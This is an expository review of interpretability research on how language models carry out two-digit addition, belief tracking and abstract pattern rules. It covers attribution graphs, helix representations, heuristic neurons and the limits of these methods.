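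After ruling out the alternative procedures they can think of, researchers still have to state what else their conclusion depends on. Lin and Liu propose that anyone making a causal claim in a paper should identify it as causal in the abstract, explain which evidence singles out that cause, list the assumptions behind the claim, state what would count against each one, and discuss what happens to the conclusion if one fails. In activation patching, one assumption is that the patch does not activate a normally inactive pathway. A large effect on the output does not confirm this assumption, because such a pathway could be producing the effect.

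Lin and Liu admit that such sections could turn into boilerplate. A good way to avoid this is to pair each assumption with a result that would make the researcher give it up. For the claim that a network adds by the Clock, the list might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The usual order of the numbers is the right one for analysing the network | The activations use every frequency, as they seemed to for multiplication |
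| Linear maps can read the cosines and sines of $a+b$ from the MLP | The maps explain little of the variance on unseen pairs |
| The remaining variation does not affect the answer | Answers change when exact cosines and sines replace the activations |
| The network multiplies and does not average | The gradients are symmetric, or the logits depend on $a-b$ |

A list like this can cover only the alternatives that someone has already thought of. The last row would have been hard to write in January 2023, when Nanda and colleagues published the Fourier procedure, because Zhong and colleagues did not describe the Pizza procedure until that June. If possible, the researcher should also report how much of the network's internal variation the procedure leaves unexplained, since the unexplained part might contain signs of another procedure.

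## Attempts in large language models

Researchers who study modular addition can test a small network on every input and compare it with known alternative procedures. A large language model can also add, but it uses the same layers for everything else, and nobody has a list of the procedures it might have learned. Two-digit addition is a good test case because several groups have traced it with different methods, and their descriptions do not obviously agree.

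### How to build an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), published in March by the AI company Anthropic, describes a way to trace the computation behind a single output. The method starts by training a second network, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs, with a penalty for having many units active at once. These units, called *features*, are meant to be easier to interpret than the model's own neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can help reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, has 30 million features, and an average of about 235 are active per token.

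The researchers then build a graph for one prompt:

1. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder and freeze the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. They also add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes". On this prompt, the resulting *local replacement model* gives exactly the same output as the original.
2. They draw an edge from each active feature $s$ to each later feature $t$ that it affects. With attention frozen, the effect is linear, so the edge has the weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to the input that determines whether it is active.
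3. They prune the graph, typically removing nine tenths of the nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.
4. They label features by looking at the texts that activate them and the outputs they promote, and group similar ones by hand into *supernodes*.
5. They suppress a supernode in the original model and check whether other supernodes and the output change as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because everything before it describes the replacement model.

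### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To label features for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. For sums in this range and format, the plot is a complete record of when the feature is active, so they did not have to rely on sample texts.

The graph has two main routes, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit.

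| Step | Approximate sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number | The second number is near 57 | The second number ends in 9 |
| Look up the pair | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The two results meet in features for a sum whose last two digits are 95, which promote the answer. Suppose "near 92" covers the numbers from 88 to 97. Only one of them ends in 5, so neither route has to be exact by itself. (The real graph also has a route of intermediate precision.)

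In this graph, the approximate route supplies the 9 in 95 directly, and nothing carries a 1. Children at school learn to add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry 1 to the tens column. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got the answer, and it described the school method, including the carry. The graph for that longer prompt contained the same features as the graph for the short one, so the model's explanation does not match what the researchers found.

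The lookup step in the middle row might seem unnecessary, but there is a neat argument that the model needs something like it. A feature adds up its inputs before applying a threshold. If its inputs come straight from the two numbers, their total is $g(a) + h(b)$ for some functions $g$ and $h$. It follows that

$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)].$$

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each of two numbers and activates when the total exceeds a threshold. To detect sums of 5, it has to activate on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold, and the feature wrongly activates on a sum of 4 or 6. No such feature can detect a sum in one step. Detecting particular pairs first, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", avoids the problem.

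To check the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of each supernode's activation in the original model. Doing this to the "ends in 6" features weakened the last-digit route but left the approximate route mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the last digit one would get by adding 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact numbers. Suppressing the approximate features did not affect the last-digit route, as expected from the graph.

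A more precise test used a list of academic references in which the model was completing the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995, so the feature for adding the final digits 6 and 9 was active. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is close to an interchange intervention, and it also shows that the digit lookup works in text with no plus sign.

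The tests support both routes but do not show that they are enough to produce the answer. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether the parts they highlight are enough, because their diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that recognise a maths problem. They also didn't replace the features with a program that does the lookups.

### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied three open models on the same 10,000 sums. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

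In GPT-J, part of the representation of a number grows steadily with the number, and other parts repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the residual stream at the number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^T,$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix and the periods $T_1, \dots, T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. With one period, this traces a helix, which goes round a circle as it climbs. With four, it is a helix with several circles that share one upward direction. They chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

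To add two numbers, one adds their angles on each circle, as in the Fourier procedure for modular addition:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

Neighbouring answers are only 3.6° apart on the largest circle. The smaller circles help separate them, much as extra frequencies do in modular addition. But 95 and 195 fall at the same point on every circle, so the part that grows with the number has to separate them.

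Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the representation by patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, inserted a vector for the right one, and measured how far the logit of the right answer rose. The real vector raised it by 8.34 at the best layer and the fitted helix by 7.21, or 86% as much. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. The helix is less successful for some other tasks. When the model multiplied by 1.5, a general-purpose compression of the same size did better than the helix, so the representation of a number probably contains more than a helix.

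They then proposed a procedure for GPT-J:

1. Represent $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own tokens.
2. Use attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, to copy both helices to the last token.
3. Use the MLPs in layers 14–18 to turn them into the helix for $a+b$.
4. Use the MLPs in layers 19–27 to turn that helix into logits.

A small subgraph of the model accounts for most of this effect. Patching 20 of the 448 heads recovers 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them, and patching 11 of the 28 MLPs recovers 95%. With only 1% of the neurons running and the rest replaced by averages, GPT-J still answers 80% of the prompts.

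They came closer to testing the procedure by replacing the inputs to those neurons with formulas. For each neuron, they fitted a sum of linear terms and waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. With these formulas, the model performed about 75% as well as with the real inputs. However, the formulas use $a+b$ directly, so the test skips the step in which the model computes the sum.

That step is also the one Kantamneni and Tegmark could not explain. They call the procedure the Clock and suspect that the MLPs multiply sines and cosines, but they could not isolate this computation. The Pizza procedure also starts with points for $a$ and $b$ on a circle and ends with a point for $a+b$, so finding these points does not show which procedure the model uses. The evidence is weaker for Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for $a+b$ has less effect on the answer than in the other two models.

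### Addition by many rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, arguing that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each push towards some answers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. Their prompts covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with numbers up to 1,000 for Llama3-8B. They found and tested the circuit using only prompts that the model answered correctly.

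Activation patching in Llama3-8B gave a circuit with a few attention heads and most of the MLPs. Its faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations, on a scale from 0 (everything ablated) to 1 (the full model). Within the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that one.

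Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each of these neurons is active. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it promotes the numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", it slightly promotes the right answer, 158, but also the numbers around it, so the choice among them depends on other neurons with other rules. Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when it is even, and pass this information to later layers.

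An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. The standard was fairly loose, since a neuron counted as a match if the overlap between the prompts that activated it and those covered by the rule was above 0.6.

Two ablation experiments support the labels. In the first, the researchers removed all the neurons for one rule. Accuracy on the prompts that rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. In the second, they identified the rules that apply to each prompt and removed the neurons that best match those rules. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules do not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training.

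These experiments show that the neurons matter on the prompts their labels describe. They do not show that the rules would produce the right answers if someone ran them, and the labels can't be used to test this because they leave out how strongly each rule promotes each answer. These strengths seem to matter. The prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total, so a list of which rules apply could not have predicted the errors.

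### Whether the accounts conflict

| | Attribution graph | Helix | Heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | One sum in detail; activity of features on all sums of numbers up to 99 | Sums of numbers up to 99 | Four operations on numbers up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B |
| Wiring | Links between features, with attention frozen | Links between heads and MLPs in GPT-J | Heads and MLPs, but not links between neurons |
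| Operations | When each feature is active and what it promotes | How the model represents numbers and what neurons read; not how $a+b$ arises | Type of rule for most top neurons; not its strength |
| Procedure sufficiency | Not tested | Tested in part, with $a+b$ supplied | Not tested |

The accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. The last-digit route in Claude 3.5 Haiku does the same job as the period-10 circle, and the approximate route does roughly the job of the largest circle and the linear part. Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as high- and low-precision versions of the helix method. They also found many of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues had described, but these were ordered, with some features looking up pairs of digits and passing the result to others. They suggest "graph of heuristics" as a better name.

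The disagreement is partly about the word "algorithm". Nikankin and colleagues contrast their rules with an algorithm, but a set of parallel rules would also be an algorithm if someone stated it exactly enough to run. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly argues that the singular label "addition circuit" suggests one self-contained mechanism, whereas researchers have found several that interact.

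The two views also disagree about facts. Ameisen and colleagues found features for numbers that begin with certain digits, such as 9 or 95, which waves do not describe well. Nikankin and colleagues also regard waves as only part of the mechanism. The two views lead to different predictions about numbers that are 100 apart, which sit at the same point on every circle in the helix. If a neuron is active between 150 and 180 because a wave with period 100 exceeds a threshold, it should also be active between 250 and 280, unless the linear part of the helix prevents it. A neuron that had memorised the range from 150 to 180 would not be expected to respond between 250 and 280.

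Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, although they did not test the two accounts against each other. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. It does not move six steps round a circle, even though it represents months on a circle with period 12.

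The evidence comes from interchange interventions with linear maps. Feucht and colleagues could swap the month or the number of months between prompts just before the MLP in layer 18 and get the predicted answer over 95% of the time. Just after the MLP, swapping the month worked much less often, but swapping the answer worked almost every time. They then copied the result from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, and the model tended to answer 14. Across all the month questions, this kind of swap never gave a month, and it gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting some answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent hundreds when it works with months. One would expect this error from circles, which cannot distinguish 14 from 114.

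Feucht and colleagues also found 28 neurons in layer 18 that take part in addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The neurons form groups, each with its own period. For example, a neuron that is active for every tenth sum writes to the circle with period 10. Its activity looks like a simple rule about the last digit, and its output looks like part of a wave, so both descriptions seem to be right for these neurons. The circles may not fully explain the addition, because the team had to amplify them tenfold to control the answer reliably.

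The month study also shows the risk of inferring an operation from a representation. The model represents months on a circle and can recover a month's position on it, but the answer is not yet on that circle at the layer where the addition happens.

None of these accounts covers long numbers. They study cases where each number is a single token, so the model never has to line up columns of digits. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested larger models on longer sums and found that all of them did badly as the numbers grew. Most errors came from misaligning the numbers or from mishandling a carry when two digits add up to 9 or 10. Together, these made up 87.9% of errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model needs some way to align digits and carry to add long numbers, and the accounts of two-digit addition don't include a mechanism for either.

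### Tracking what a character believes

Addition happens largely in parallel, but some proposed procedures have steps that must happen in order. In 2025, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues proposed such a procedure for how Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks characters' beliefs. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds.

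Their causal model gives each character, container and drink an *ordering ID*, which records whether it came first or second in the story. To answer a question, the model performs two *lookbacks*. In each, it keeps one copy of an ID next to the information it will need and carries another forward as a pointer. Attention later matches the two copies and fetches the information.

1. The *binding lookback* uses the IDs of the character and container in the question to find the ID of the matching drink.
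2. The *answer lookback* uses the drink's ID to find the drink itself.

If the story mentions that one character can see the other, a third lookback adds what the observer has learned.

The causal model predicts different answers depending on what a researcher copies between stories. Suppose that in the first story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. In the second story, Carla fills her cup with tea, and then Bob fills his bottle with water. In both prompts, the question is what Bob believes is in the bottle.

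| Copied from the second story into the first | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | beer |
| The pointer, "second drink" | coffee |
| The drink that the pointer fetched | water |

The answer "coffee" is informative because it is wrong in both stories, so a model that simply carried the name of Bob's drink forward would never give it. Prakash and colleagues found both predicted effects, and the pointer's effect appeared in earlier layers than that of the fetched drink.

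This is good evidence for the variables and their order. It is weaker evidence for the operations, because an interchange intervention copies the model's own activations and can work even if nobody knows how the model assigns an ordering ID or matches the two copies. The stories also follow a fixed pattern with two characters and two containers, so the experiment doesn't test how the model handles longer or messier stories.

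### Applying an abstract rule

The other multi-step claim concerns patterns such as "cup pen cup", where the first and third words match (ABA), or "cup pen pen", where the second and third do (ABB). After seeing an example, the model has to complete a new pair of words, such as "dog sun", by the same rule. According to a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, which Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, summarise, pretrained language models do this with three kinds of attention heads:

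1. *Symbol abstraction heads* replace each word with a variable. In "cup pen cup", the third word becomes A because it matches the first.
2. *Symbolic induction heads* work with the variables and predict that the next one is A.
3. *Retrieval heads* turn A back into a word, in this case "dog".

The evidence for the first kind combines where the heads read from, what their outputs have in common, and what happens when researchers patch them. This evidence goes well beyond naming the heads' role, but it doesn't test whether the three steps can replace the heads.

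Li and Webb trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task to see when this mechanism develops. To test whether a head carries the variable and not just the word, they compared examples with different rules but the same last word, such as "cup pen pen" and "pen cup pen". By patching between such pairs, they found three first-layer heads that behave like symbol abstraction heads. These heads attend from the third word to the earlier word that matches it, and their output depends on the rule, not on the words.

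Only the first step was the same. Li and Webb found no sign that their models used the other two kinds of heads. Instead, the models seemed to store the two new words in separate subspaces at the final position, then rotate these subspaces according to the rule so that the right word ended up where the output is read. The evidence for the rotation comes from plots of the activations and from linear decoders, so it is less direct than the patching evidence for the first step.

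Li and Webb measured the first step by swapping the average activation for A with that for B at the third word and counting how often the model switched to the other rule's answer, which they call the flip rate. It was near 0% in models trained on 200 examples and 100% in models trained on at least 100,000.

Another comparison shows that a model can be accurate on data like its training set without using the procedure. In some training sets, every word appeared only as an A or only as a B, so a model could succeed by memorising each word's role. Models trained on these sets were almost perfect on new examples of the same kind, but their flip rate was near 0%, compared with 98% for models whose training words could take either role. When Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time, models with a small vocabulary failed, but those with a larger one still did well.

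Even multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention heads, developed a high flip rate. The measurement can therefore show that a network uses the variable A or B, but not that it computes the variable with the heads described above.

### What makes large models harder

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues went further for addition, because they could list all the inputs and examine the connections between every feature that matters. In a model smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found that features for "ends in 5" receive input from both "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8", as a general procedure would require. Graphs are harder to combine outside arithmetic. They collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that promotes this word in all twelve. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight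 for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are the successes.

The replacement model is also an imperfect copy. The best transcoder for an 18-layer test model matched the original's next-token prediction only about half the time, on prompts where the original was right but not very confident. An attribution graph doesn't show this gap because its error nodes make the two models agree exactly on the chosen prompt. To test whether the two models also work alike internally, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both in the same way. The effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

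The type of transcoder can change the number of steps in the graph. On a prompt about capital cities, a transcoder with separate features for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark activating each other in a chain. A cross-layer transcoder merges such chains into single early features. This makes the graph easier to read, but a step in the graph is not necessarily a single step in the model's procedure.

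Freezing attention removes other steps from the graph. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", an induction head finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the word after it. The graph shows only that "Sally" in the text leads to "Sally" in the output. It leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is the main part of the algorithm.

Researchers name the features and decide which ones belong together. Even in arithmetic, they mislabelled features when they relied on sample texts. For example, they labelled the feature for "6 plus 9" as one for sums that end in 5. They found the error by plotting all 10,000 sums, but there is no such complete set of inputs for a medical diagnosis or a refusal. Intervention tests might not catch a wrong label either, because they usually suppress a whole group of features and check only the direction of the effect. Researchers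 also tend to report the layer where the intervention worked best.

Finally, large models often reach an answer by several routes at once. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activates features for Texas and then for Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But the graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that does not go through Texas. One route can compensate for another, as with GPT-2 small's backup heads, so researchers would have to control all the known routes together. For 36 + 59, they could compute the approximate sum and the last digit with a program, write both results into the model in place of the features that normally supply them, and check whether the model still answers 95.
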